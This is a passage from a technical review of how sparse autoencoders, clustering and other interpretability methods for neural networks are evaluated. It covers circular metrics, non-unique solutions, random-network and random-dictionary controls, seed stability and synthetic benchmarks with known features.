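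*Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022) extends this correction to k-means, the algorithm ACE uses. The original version assumes the amount of noise is known, which is unrealistic for a network's activations. According to *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026), estimating the noise involves a trade-off between avoiding false positives and detecting real differences.

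A result can also hold on new data but be uninformative because the comparison is too weak. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* estimates that more than three thousand studies in that field have accepted a new explanation because it beat a null model that left out known facts. Predicting the sentiment of film reviews better than chance is a similarly weak test of a latent, because a count of the word "great" would also pass it.

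### Scoring an extractor on its own objective

In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) studied objective circularity in explanations that rate how important each word of a text is to a network's prediction. Occlusion, one method for producing these explanations, defines a word's importance as how much deleting it changes the prediction. Deletion rank correlation, a metric for evaluating them, measures whether deleting words rated more important changes the prediction more. Zhou and Shah point out that occlusion gets the maximum score of 1 on every text, because the metric ranks words by the same change in prediction that occlusion uses to rate them.

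An explanation can get a perfect score of this kind and still be misleading. If a review calls a film great, superb and beautiful, deleting any one of these words may barely change the prediction that the review is positive. Occlusion then assigns each word a low importance score, although the three together determine the prediction.

Zhou and Shah argue more broadly that a computer can often search directly for the explanation that maximises a metric. They did this for a combination of two popular metrics, one measuring how far the prediction falls as the most important words are removed, and the other how quickly it recovers as they are put back. On a sentiment classifier, their search scored 0.72, compared with 0.65 for the best standard method and about 0.01 for random explanations. Conversely, anyone can put a favourite method first by inventing a metric that measures how close other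 explanations come to that method's output. An SAE graded against a dictionary from the same kind of SAE has much the same advantage.

Optimising a metric does not necessarily produce bad explanations. Zhou and Shah's optimised explanations also did well on average on several other metrics, and were competitive in tests with known right answers. These other results are the evidence that the explanations are good, because the search would have maximised the target metric even if that metric were worthless.

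### Four clusters on a circle

The simplest case of non-uniqueness needs only two neurons. Suppose a layer's activations lie evenly around a circle, and a researcher runs k-means with four clusters. The best solution divides the circle into four 90-degree arcs, and replacing every activation with the centre of its cluster preserves 81 per cent of the variance. The data contain no clusters, although this score may look like strong evidence for four concepts. Rotating all four boundaries together by any angle preserves the same 81 per cent.

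Suppose a unit (a neuron or a latent) fires on the arc from 0 to 90 degrees. Its precision against a cluster is the share of the activations it fires on that belong to that cluster. If one run of k-means puts its boundaries at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the unit matches a cluster exactly and its precision is 100 per cent. If the next run rotates the boundaries by 45 degrees, the unit's arc is split equally between two clusters and its best precision is 50 per cent. Its best precision averages 75 per cent over all possible boundary positions. The unit has not changed, and none of these figures describes a property of it. Collecting more activations would not help, because each set of boundaries gives the same precision on new points.

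Agreement between runs is not a reliable sign of real clusters, though disagreement would warn the researcher here. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) reviews results for an idealised k-means that always finds the best solution. With enough data, its runs agree if there is a single best solution and disagree if there are several, whether or not the number of clusters is right. Several solutions usually tie for best because the data are symmetric, like the circle. If the activations were a little denser in one place, one position of the boundaries could become the best. Every run would then find the same four clusters, even though the activations had no real clusters.

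In practice, k-means can also get stuck in suboptimal solutions, which gives disagreement between runs some diagnostic value. If the data has two well-separated groups and the researcher looks for three, a run may split either group, so runs often disagree.

A circle in a network's activations is similarly ambiguous. It may be one two-dimensional feature or the result of several correlated one-dimensional features compressed into the layer. Shi and colleagues consider this question contested and note that an SAE can return a reconstruction even when the features violate its assumptions.

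### A tree that names the wrong cause

Surrogate trees have a similar problem when inputs are correlated. Suppose the network for approving loans rejects everyone who has missed a payment and uses no other input. Missed payments usually lead to late fees, so the missed-payment and late-fee inputs have the same value for 98 per cent of applicants. A tree that tests only for late fees then has a fidelity of 98 per cent. It does equally well on new applicants, and anyone who reads it will wrongly conclude that the network penalises late fees.

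The fitting procedure might choose late fees because the researcher's data leave out missed payments. It can also choose them by chance when it has few applicants to learn from, which is often the case after several splits. In a sample of 30, the two inputs match for every applicant more than half the time (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55), and the data then provide no basis for preferring either one.

The researcher can expose the mistake by varying the inputs independently. To do this, the researcher runs the network on artificial applications in which all four combinations of missed payments and late fees are equally common. The tree's output now matches the network's only when the two inputs have the same value, which is half the time. TREPAN's artificial inputs could also reveal the mistake, but only if they break the correlation between the two inputs. The researcher also has to think of varying missed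 payments, and interventions have other limits.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, proved that even an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead people about which inputs a model uses. This is possible when the remaining inputs carry enough information to reconstruct the ones the explanation leaves out. They then tested misleading explanations on experts in law and criminal justice. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, and made it from readable rules so that they knew exactly how it worked. They also generated an explanation that imitated the model closely but left out race and gender and included factors such as previous time in jail. Experts who saw this explanation were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model than experts who saw its actual rules.

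### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Mathematicians have worked out conditions under which a sparse dictionary has only one possible solution. The restaurant review with activation (2.6, 0.8) shows why sparsity matters. The French and food directions reconstruct it exactly, but so do (1, 0) and (0, 1), with strengths of 2.6 and 0.8. If texts can be French and about food in any proportion, and the dictionary may use two latents for each text, many pairs of directions reconstruct every activation perfectly. If instead every text is either French or about food, but not both, the activations lie on two lines. A dictionary that may use only one latent per text must then have its two directions along those lines to reconstruct every activation perfectly.

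Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved a general version. Suppose each activation is a sum of at most k out of m true directions, and no two different such sums give the same activation. With enough varied samples, any dictionary of m directions that perfectly reconstructs every sample, using at most k directions each, must match the true one except for the order and length of the directions.

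It is enough to have k + 1 random samples for every possible combination of k directions. With ten directions and two active at a time, there are 45 combinations, so 135 samples suffice. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, 40 active at a time, on 512 million tokens from a language model. For a dictionary of this size, the guarantee would require about 10⁹⁸ samples. Far fewer might be enough in practice, but the theorem does not show this. The theorem also requires perfect reconstruction, which real SAEs don't achieve.

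*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives a uniqueness theorem that also applies when the number of features is unknown and when features outnumber neurons. The theorem limits how many features an input may contain. It identifies the smallest set of features that accounts for the data, but a network might not use that set.

These theorems describe what the data determine, regardless of the method used to find it. An SAE is one method, and its simple encoder has to calculate every strength in a single step. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, June 2025) showed that SAEs generally fail to recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse.

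One of their examples has three features and two neurons. The first feature points along (1, 0), the second along (0, 1), and the third opposite the second, along (0, −1). On one input their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The second and third largely cancel, which leaves the activation (0.5, 0.2). An SAE that has learned all three directions correctly then outputs strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second feature, which was the strongest, now ranks below the first, and the third is missing. Yet the decoder rebuilds the activation exactly, since 0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 1) = (0.5, 0.2). The sparsity penalty is also lower for these wrong strengths, which add up to 0.7, than for the true ones, which add up to 2.3.

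If features are so rare that almost no input contains two of them, they can't cancel. Cui and colleagues proved that in this limit the best SAE is unique and recovers every feature. Their theorem assumes that no two features point in partly the same direction, as the features for French and food do. It is also unclear how close real networks come to this limit. The SAEs in SAEBench typically had many latents active at once, which suggests that most inputs contain many features.

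*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows that an SAE can reach zero reconstruction error without recovering any true feature. In one example with four known features, the error was close to zero although the learned directions did not match the features. This is consistent with the uniqueness theorem of Cui and colleagues, which assumes that the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features and uses the same weights in its encoder and decoder. Tang and colleagues allow separate weights, and they show that the problem has many solutions when latents outnumber features. Their remedy, feature anchoring, improved recovery considerably, but it works by tying some latents to directions that must already be known.

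Even a correct dictionary does not determine which latents should activate. A dictionary might have directions for French and food and a third direction, (0, 1). One encoder could represent the restaurant review with the French and food latents, and another could use the French latent and the third latent. Both representations are exact and use two latents. Nelson and colleagues proved that for some dictionaries, every encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs.

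Nelson and colleagues also worked out when two separately trained SAEs must nearly agree. Reconstruction must be accurate, and the data must cover the activations densely. Latents that fire together must point in sufficiently different directions and occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Researchers can estimate how distinct the directions are in a trained SAE, which makes this theory more practical than the older conditions. But it guarantees agreement between training runs, which Nelson and colleagues describe as only a prerequisite for finding a network's true concepts.

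### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Explanations of how a network computes its output can also be non-unique. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough for a computer to list all its circuits, the parts of the network that connect inputs to output. The researchers found 85 circuits that each gave every correct answer without the rest of the network. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fit the neurons' activations. They found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all.

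The team also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that could correspond to the steps of each. They tested each match causally, by changing a step in the algorithm, making the matching change to the neurons, and checking whether the outputs still agreed. They found 159 matches that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm, so even interventions did not settle which algorithm the network uses.

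XOR has only four possible pairs of inputs, so many explanations can be expected to fit. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several gates at once, up to four, the number of explanations fell. But the median number of explanations based on circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the choice to one. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models might not have this problem, but they argue that someone would have to show why.

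### Where self-derived references are legitimate

Anyone who makes a claim about a network has to check the claim against the network. For some claims, the network's own outputs or activations are the right standard.

Suppose a bank only wants a simple rule that predicts what its network will decide about next month's applicants. The tree that tests for late fees does this with 98 per cent accuracy, and it doesn't matter that the network uses missed payments instead. Fidelity on new applicants directly measures what the bank wants to know, provided the applicants stay similar. If the bank abolished late fees, for example, the tree would predict that the network approves everyone.

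The same goes for compression. Replacing each activation on the circle with one of four cluster labels preserves 81 per cent of the variance wherever the boundaries fall, so someone who only needs a compact code can use any of the solutions. Explained variance is also a fair measure of how well an SAE compresses activations into a given number of active latents.

Extracted concepts can also suggest hypotheses, and the search can be circular as long as the later test is independent. Kriegeskorte and colleagues regard selective analysis as a powerful tool when the selection cannot bias the result. A researcher may therefore search all 16,000 latents for one that seems to respond to sarcasm, then test it on new labelled texts.

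Some researchers go further and doubt that a mechanistic explanation needs to be unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control a network. They compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. The pragmatic view is convincing when people need only prediction or control, but it would not have helped the experts in the bail study, who had to decide whether to trust a model. The explanation they saw predicted the model's decisions well, but their trust depended on whether the model used race and gender, which they could not learn from the explanation's fidelity.

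## Control comparisons with random networks, random dictionaries and repeated runs

A score meant to show that a network has learned concepts should fall when the learning is removed. As a control, researchers replace the network, or the dictionary used to explain it, with a random one and compute the score again. If the score barely changes, a high value is not evidence of learning.

The best-known precedent is a test of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers and found that some popular methods still produced almost the same maps. Those maps had looked convincing largely because they traced the edges of objects, which are in the image whatever the network has learned.

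### Random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they trained SAEs on the ordinary model and on several altered versions:

- The model at step 0, with the random weights it had before any training.
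- A re-randomised model, in which random numbers with the same mean and variance replaced the trained weights of each matrix.
- A re-randomised model that kept its trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input.
- A noise control, which kept all the trained weights but gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, so that two occurrences of "dog" had nothing in common.

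Heap and colleagues trained most of the SAEs on 100 million tokens and sampled 100 latents from each. They had a language model describe each latent and scored the descriptions by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. The score is the probability that the scoring model ranks a correct example above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

For the largest Pythia model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Explained variance was also broadly similar for trained and random networks. Training SAEs on a billion tokens did not change these findings.

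The automated interpretability score was also insensitive to SAE quality. Heap and colleagues trained very small SAEs on the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, with only twice as many latents as activation dimensions and four latents active at a time. These SAEs differed clearly from the full-sized ones in explained variance, but their automated interpretability scores were similar.

Some latents from random networks are easy to describe and to predict because they respond to a token regardless of its meaning. One latent from a fully re-randomised network fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Another fired on "Christian" both in "Christian leaders" and in the name of Hans Christian Andersen.

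A network needs no training to produce such latents, because random weights pass on structure that is already in the text. Take the restaurant review with activation (2.6, 0.8), made up of French at strength 2 and food at strength 1. Suppose a layer with arbitrary weights turns every activation (a, b) into (a − b, 2a + b). The French direction (1, 0) becomes (1, 2), the food direction (0.6, 0.8) becomes (−0.2, 2), and the review becomes

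2 × (1, 2) + 1 × (−0.2, 2) = (1.8, 6).

The directions have changed, but the strengths are still 2 and 1. If features were sparse before this layer, they remain sparse after it, and we can use an SAE to look for them in the same way.

Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues passed word vectors and Gaussian noise through small random networks that included them. In both cases, SAEs could represent the outputs more sparsely than the inputs at the same explained variance. Random networks may therefore create some sparse structure as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in the Pythia experiments.

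They also propose a rough measure of how abstract a latent is. They take the passages on which the latent fires most strongly, calculate the share of its activation that falls on each distinct token, and compute the entropy of these shares. A latent that fires only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. In trained networks, average entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In random networks, it was generally lower and did not rise this way.

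High entropy alone does not make a latent abstract. Entropy was consistently high in the noise control, where latents fired on assorted tokens and the descriptions predicted them badly. Unlike the controls, the trained network had some latents with both high entropy and a high interpretability score. These latents fired on many different tokens, but a short description still covered them. In the random networks, descriptions tended to do worse when a latent's tokens were more varied.

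One could object that the random network does represent the token "Stark", so the SAE is right to report it. Heap and colleagues accept that an SAE may faithfully describe a random network's simple computation, and they don't claim that SAEs miss what trained networks have learned. Their control gives us reason not to infer learned concepts from a high average score, but a particular latent from a trained network may still be one.

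The difference between trained and random networks was clearer in some earlier work, in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from a trained chess-playing network than from a random one. Heap and colleagues, who cite this work, suggest that language is unusual because its rare elements, such as uncommon words, already correspond to meanings. In chess, no single symbol in the record of a game stands for a concept such as a knight fork.

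Scores that use labels from outside the network also distinguish trained networks from random ones better. For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with about 16,000 latents on one layer of the billion-parameter Pythia model, both before training (step 0) and after it. The SAEs from the trained model did much better on sparse probing and spurious correlation removal, but only slightly better on automated interpretability. In one version of spurious correlation removal, a classifier learns to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. The researcher then zeroes a few latents related to gender and measures how much the classifier improves on a balanced set of biographies.

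When Karvonen and colleagues probed the whole activation instead of a few latents, accuracy was 94 per cent for the trained model and 84 per cent for the random one, so much of the information a probe needs is evidently in the words themselves. The trained model's activations also contain more for an SAE to find, so a better sparse probing score does not show that the SAE divided them up correctly.

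The random model even scored higher than the trained one on targeted probe perturbation, which zeroes the latents associated with one class and checks that only the probe for that class loses accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, because probes on the random model start from a lower accuracy. The same caution applies to spurious correlation removal, where the trained model scored higher. The choice of random network also matters. Heap and colleagues found that re-randomised networks, whose weights have the same scale as the trained ones, resembled the trained network more closely than the step-0 network did. SAEBench used only the step-0 network, which may have made the random and trained models easier to tell apart.

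### Random dictionaries

A second kind of control keeps the trained network and randomises part of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. They used 500 million tokens of web text, and repeated the experiment on a later layer and on Llama-3-8B. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

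- In the frozen decoder, each latent's direction is random and never changes. The encoder still learns when each latent should fire.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction starts at random and can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting direction must stay at or above 0.8. Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that decide which inputs drive each latent are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the thresholds for firing and the decoder's directions.

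Korznikov and colleagues report that these baselines match fully trained SAEs. The soft-frozen decoder baseline scored 0.79 on explained variance, which measures reconstruction, against 0.85 for the trained SAEs. It scored 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, which changes one attribute of a city, such as its country, while leaving the others alone. The frozen decoder baseline scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing.

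The headline comparison therefore combines the best results from different baselines, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE throughout. The table shows averages over three runs for one SAE design at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 latents active at a time.

| Score | Fully trained SAE | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
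| Sparse probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Fixing the directions completely makes reconstruction and editing much worse. The fixed directions still depend partly on the network, because Korznikov and colleagues drew them from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so they tend to point where activations vary most. With directions drawn uniformly instead, explained variance fell to 0.43 and the sparse probing score to 0.67.

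In 30 comparisons across all the models and layers, the fully trained SAE had significantly higher explained variance than the restricted one in all 30, a significantly better sparse probing score in 21, and a significantly better causal editing score in 20. "Match" is therefore too strong for the results as a whole, although some of the gaps are small.

The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to the trained SAE, so it matters whether it is really random. Korznikov and colleagues argue that it nearly is. They calculate that a given feature has less than a 1 in 10³¹⁵ chance of lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any of the 73,728 starting directions, so practically no latent can point exactly at a feature.

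But a latent can get a good deal closer than chance without pointing exactly at the feature. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. If a latent starts at right angles to a feature and turns towards it by 37 degrees, its cosine with the feature rises from 0 to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. With 73,728 random starts in 2,304 dimensions, the best one will already have a cosine of about 0.09 with the feature, and turning it as far as the rule allows gives

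0.8 × 0.09 + 0.6 × √(1 − 0.09²) ≈ 0.67.

Two unrelated directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The soft-frozen decoder's rule is loose enough that two latents that start at right angles can both turn until their cosine is 0.96, so the decoder is better described as a dictionary with limited learning than as a random one.

Korznikov and colleagues also tightened the rule, which partly answers this objection. When each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with its starting direction, the best latent could reach a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 with a given feature. Explained variance fell to 0.69 and sparse probing to 0.64, but causal editing still scored 0.68, compared with 0.72 for the fully trained SAE. The editing test can change many latents at once, so it may succeed even if no single latent matches the attribute.

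The interpretability result has a different weakness, because restricting the decoder leaves most of what the automated interpretability score measures intact. The score depends on where a latent fires, which the encoder determines, and the encoder of a soft-frozen SAE is trained without restriction. The frozen encoder is the more relevant control. With it, only about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7, while the average for fully trained SAEs was 0.90. Automated interpretability can evidently detect some failures of learning in the SAE, even if it often fails to detect a random network.

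The baselines also show the effective floor of a metric. At one layer of Llama-3-8B, one version of the frozen decoder failed completely, with an explained variance of 0 and a sparse probing score of 0.5, which is what guessing would give. It still scored 0.49 on causal editing, against 0.53 for the fully trained SAE. An edit that had no effect would score about 0.5, because the score averages success at changing the chosen attribute with success at preserving the others. Most of the trained SAE's score at that layer therefore does not measure the quality of its latents.

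Sparse probing has a similar problem. Karvonen and colleagues report that probing single numbers from the activation, without any SAE, gives an accuracy of 0.65 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. A trained SAE improves on this modestly, scoring 0.72, while the frozen encoder does not improve on it, scoring 0.64. The gap between trained SAEs and the baselines widened somewhat when the probe could use five latents, with the trained SAE in the table scoring 0.85 and the best baseline 0.80.

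An SAE that fails to beat these baselines does not necessarily have the wrong latents, because the test may be too crude to reward better ones. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. Clearly beating the baselines would show that training the directions helped on that test, but other directions might have helped just as much.

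### Knockoffs and false discoveries

When researchers search a large dictionary for latents related to a label, some will match only by chance, as in the example of 16,000 latents and 100 texts labelled for sarcasm. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a statistical method called knockoffs to limit the share of selected latents that are false discoveries.

A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent. It has the same pattern of correlations with the other latents as the original, but the researcher generates it without looking at the labels, so it adds no information about them. A classifier then receives all the latents together with all their knockoffs, and learns a weight for each. The statistic for latent j is

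Wⱼ = |weight of latent j| − |weight of its knockoff|.

If a latent tells the classifier nothing about the label that the other latents don't, Wⱼ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore gives an estimate of how many strongly positive values are due to luck. To keep the expected share of false discoveries at or below 10 per cent, the researcher chooses the smallest threshold t for which

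(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1,

and selects the latents with W of at least t.

Enkhbayar applied this to an SAE with 32,768 latents, trained on the smallest Pythia model, and to 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. Estimating the correlations among all the latents would have taken far more data, so Enkhbayar tested only the 512 with the highest average activation. The method selected 129 of them, or 25 per cent. 129 selections satisfy the formula only if at most 11 latents had equally extreme negative values.

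Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75 per cent carry no signal relevant to the task, but the test does not support this. It only limits how many useless latents get selected, so it could miss any number of useful ones. If two latents both fire on "terrible", neither adds anything once the classifier has the other, and the method may reject both.

The 10 per cent limit also depends on knowing how the latents are distributed. Enkhbayar approximated them with a Gaussian distribution, which poorly fits values that are often exactly zero and never negative. The true share of false discoveries could therefore exceed 10 per cent.

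Even with a perfect model of the latents, the method would show only that a latent is associated with the label, as Enkhbayar acknowledges. A latent for the token "terrible" could pass the test in a random network too, because the word appears mostly in negative reviews. Knockoffs limit the number of associations found by chance, but a comparison with a random network is what would measure how much of an association was already in the text.

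### Agreement between repeated runs

Researchers can also rerun the same method on the same network, changing only the random seed, which sets the SAE's starting weights. A latent that appears in only one run may depend more on the seed than on the network.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on a small Pythia model, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. They then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the decoder directions and once using the encoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

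By this definition, the two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. The overlap increased with more training and decreased with larger dictionaries. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs on the small model, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Unshared latents tended to have lower automated interpretability scores, but some scored very well. One latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. The latent matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and fired on fragments of longer words. A researcher who had trained only the other SAE would have had no reason to suspect that this latent was missing. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations,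 not a complete list of the features the model uses.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic, and argue that researchers should routinely measure and improve consistency. Their measure also pairs the latents of two SAEs one to one, but then averages the pairs' cosine similarities, ignoring their signs. SAEs designed to keep a fixed number of latents active averaged 0.80 on a language model's activations. They also found that more consistent latents had more similar descriptions.

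An average cosine of 0.80 can't be compared directly with a finding that 30 per cent of latents are shared, because the two figures measure different things. If 60 per cent of the pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the rest had 0.55, the average would be 0.79, but 40 per cent of the latents would fall below the threshold of 0.7. Even 0.55 is far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, so partial matches raise the average without counting as shared.

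Song and colleagues support their measure with synthetic data, where it rose along with the recovery of known features. However, the SAE in that experiment had exactly as many latents as there were features, and the design that fixes the number of active latents was set to the right number. Under those conditions, that design was much more consistent than the standard design with a sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose found that it was less consistent than the standard design on activations from real language models.

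*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this kind, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with about 16,000 latents. On average, about 75 per cent of the other 95 runs contained a match for a given latent in one run, where a match is a latent whose direction has a cosine of at least 0.7 with the original. This test is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores the encoder, and the dictionaries were also smaller.

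Most latents were close to one extreme or the other. About 52 per cent were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it had levelled off at about 8 per cent after ten billion tokens.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents mattered more to the network's output. They zeroed random sets of stable latents, and sets of unstable ones four times as large because unstable latents fire less often. Zeroing the unstable latents only slightly changed explained variance and next-token prediction, while zeroing the stable ones did much more damage. Descriptions of unstable latents often mentioned word fragments, such as "Tor" at the start of a word. Stable latents more often had descriptions like 'the phrase "so as to" and similar constructions'. GPT-5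 could tell stable latents from unstable ones with 88 per cent accuracy from the descriptions alone.

An unstable latent may still reflect real structure in the activations. The directions of the unstable latents differed from run to run, but they lay largely in the same region of activation space, which had fewer effective dimensions than the region the stable latents occupied. This resembles the example of four clusters on a circle, where every run recovers the circle but the cluster boundaries can fall anywhere on it.

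Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about 25 per cent of the time, even though the data contained those features. Crowding features into a plane is therefore enough to cause instability, though other things may also cause it in real networks.

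Stability also distinguished trained networks from random ones, which automated interpretability scores had failed to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply and most latents became unstable. Many descriptions of these latents still got high scores. A dictionary that changes completely with the seed is therefore a warning sign, even if its automated interpretability scores are high.

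A dictionary that is stable across runs can still be wrong. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, gives the same answer every time because it has no random start, but its directions need not correspond to concepts. Among the SAEs on GPT-2, the standard design with a sparsity penalty had almost no unstable latents, but it explained less of the variance (0.83) than a less stable design with about as many active latents (0.89).

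Every run could also learn the same wrong latent, such as "French writing about food" in the restaurant example, and that latent would count as perfectly stable.

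## Experiments on synthetic activations with known features

Random controls and repeated runs can show that a score is uninformative, but they can't show that a latent is correct. Checking that requires knowing the features beforehand. One way is to invent some features, generate artificial activations from them, train an SAE on those activations, and count how many of the features it finds. The same set-up can test the scores, since a good score should be higher for SAEs that find more of the features.

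### Generating activations and measuring recovery

To make the data, the researcher gives each feature a direction, randomly chooses which features are present in each artificial input and how strongly, then multiplies each present feature's direction by its strength and adds the results. The restaurant review's activation, (2.6, 0.8), is one such sum. The SAE receives only a large collection of these sums. The directions and strengths used to make them are the ground truth.

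Elhage and colleagues (2022) built toy models in which they chose the features and training determined their directions. They trained a small network to compress a list of feature strengths f into a shorter list, x = Wf, and then reconstruct the original list as ReLU(Wᵀx + b). Each column of the matrix W is the learned direction for one feature, so a researcher can read the true directions from the weights. Some columns may be close to zero, which means the network barely represents those features. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, gave a network of this kind 32 features and eight dimensions, and the network failed to represent the ten least important features. Larger experiments omit the network and draw the directions at random, so researchers can use thousands of features and control how often each one occurs.

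The simplest measure of feature recovery looks for the latent closest to each feature. For a feature with direction fᵢ and latents with directions dⱼ, it is

recovery(fᵢ) = max over j of cos(fᵢ, dⱼ).

The researcher averages this over all the features, or counts the features above a threshold such as 0.8 or 0.95. A second measure, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), matches each latent to at most one feature. An algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total |cos(fᵢ, dⱼ)|, and the MCC is the average over those pairs.

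Nearest-latent matching and one-to-one matching give different scores when a dictionary contains duplicates. Suppose there are three true features, French (1, 0), food (0.6, 0.8) and sport (−0.6, 0.8), and an SAE has learned two copies of (1, 0) and one latent at (0, 1), halfway between food and sport. The nearest latent has a cosine of 1 with French and 0.8 with each of the other two, so the average is 0.87 and all three features reach a threshold of 0.8, even though the SAE has merged food and sport into a single latent. In a one-to-one pairing, only one of those two features can be matched to the merged latent. The other is matched to the spare copy of French, with an absolute cosine of 0.6. The MCC is then (1 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.8, and only two features reach the threshold. Shi and colleagues point out that a recovery percentage therefore means little without the matching rule.

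Ignoring the sign of the cosine can also match a feature to a latent that never fires for it. Toy networks often store two features in opposite directions, such as (0, 1) and (0, −1). A latent at (0, 1) has an absolute cosine of 1 with both, but it can't fire when only the second is present. In a well-trained SAE, Bal found 22 features that matched a latent with an absolute cosine of at least 0.9, but for two of them the latent never fired when the feature was present. In a badly trained SAE, this happened for 17 out of 22, mostly because other latents crowded out the right one.

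A full test therefore also checks when the latents fire, treating each one as a detector of its best-matching feature. Suppose a feature is present in 100 inputs, and its latent fires on 120 inputs, including 90 of those 100. The latent's precision is 90/120 = 0.75 and its recall is 90/100 = 0.9. The F1 score combines them as 2 × 0.75 × 0.9 / (0.75 + 0.9), or about 0.82.

### How many features SAEs recover

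Korznikov and colleagues, who also devised the frozen dictionaries, drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation from about 20 of them. They made the task easier by giving the SAEs exactly 3,200 latents, with about 20 active at a time. They compared four designs:

- TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each input.
- BatchTopK keeps the strongest latents across a whole batch of inputs, so one input may use more of them than another.
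- JumpReLU learns a separate firing threshold for each latent.
- Matryoshka SAEs contain a series of nested dictionaries, each of which has to reconstruct the activation by itself.

When all the features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK had a latent with a cosine above 0.8 for only three of the 3,200 features. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to identify the features, so a lack of information can't explain the other designs' failure. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a strict limit on the number of active latents for every input makes training less likely to find a different dictionary that still reconstructs the activations fairly well.

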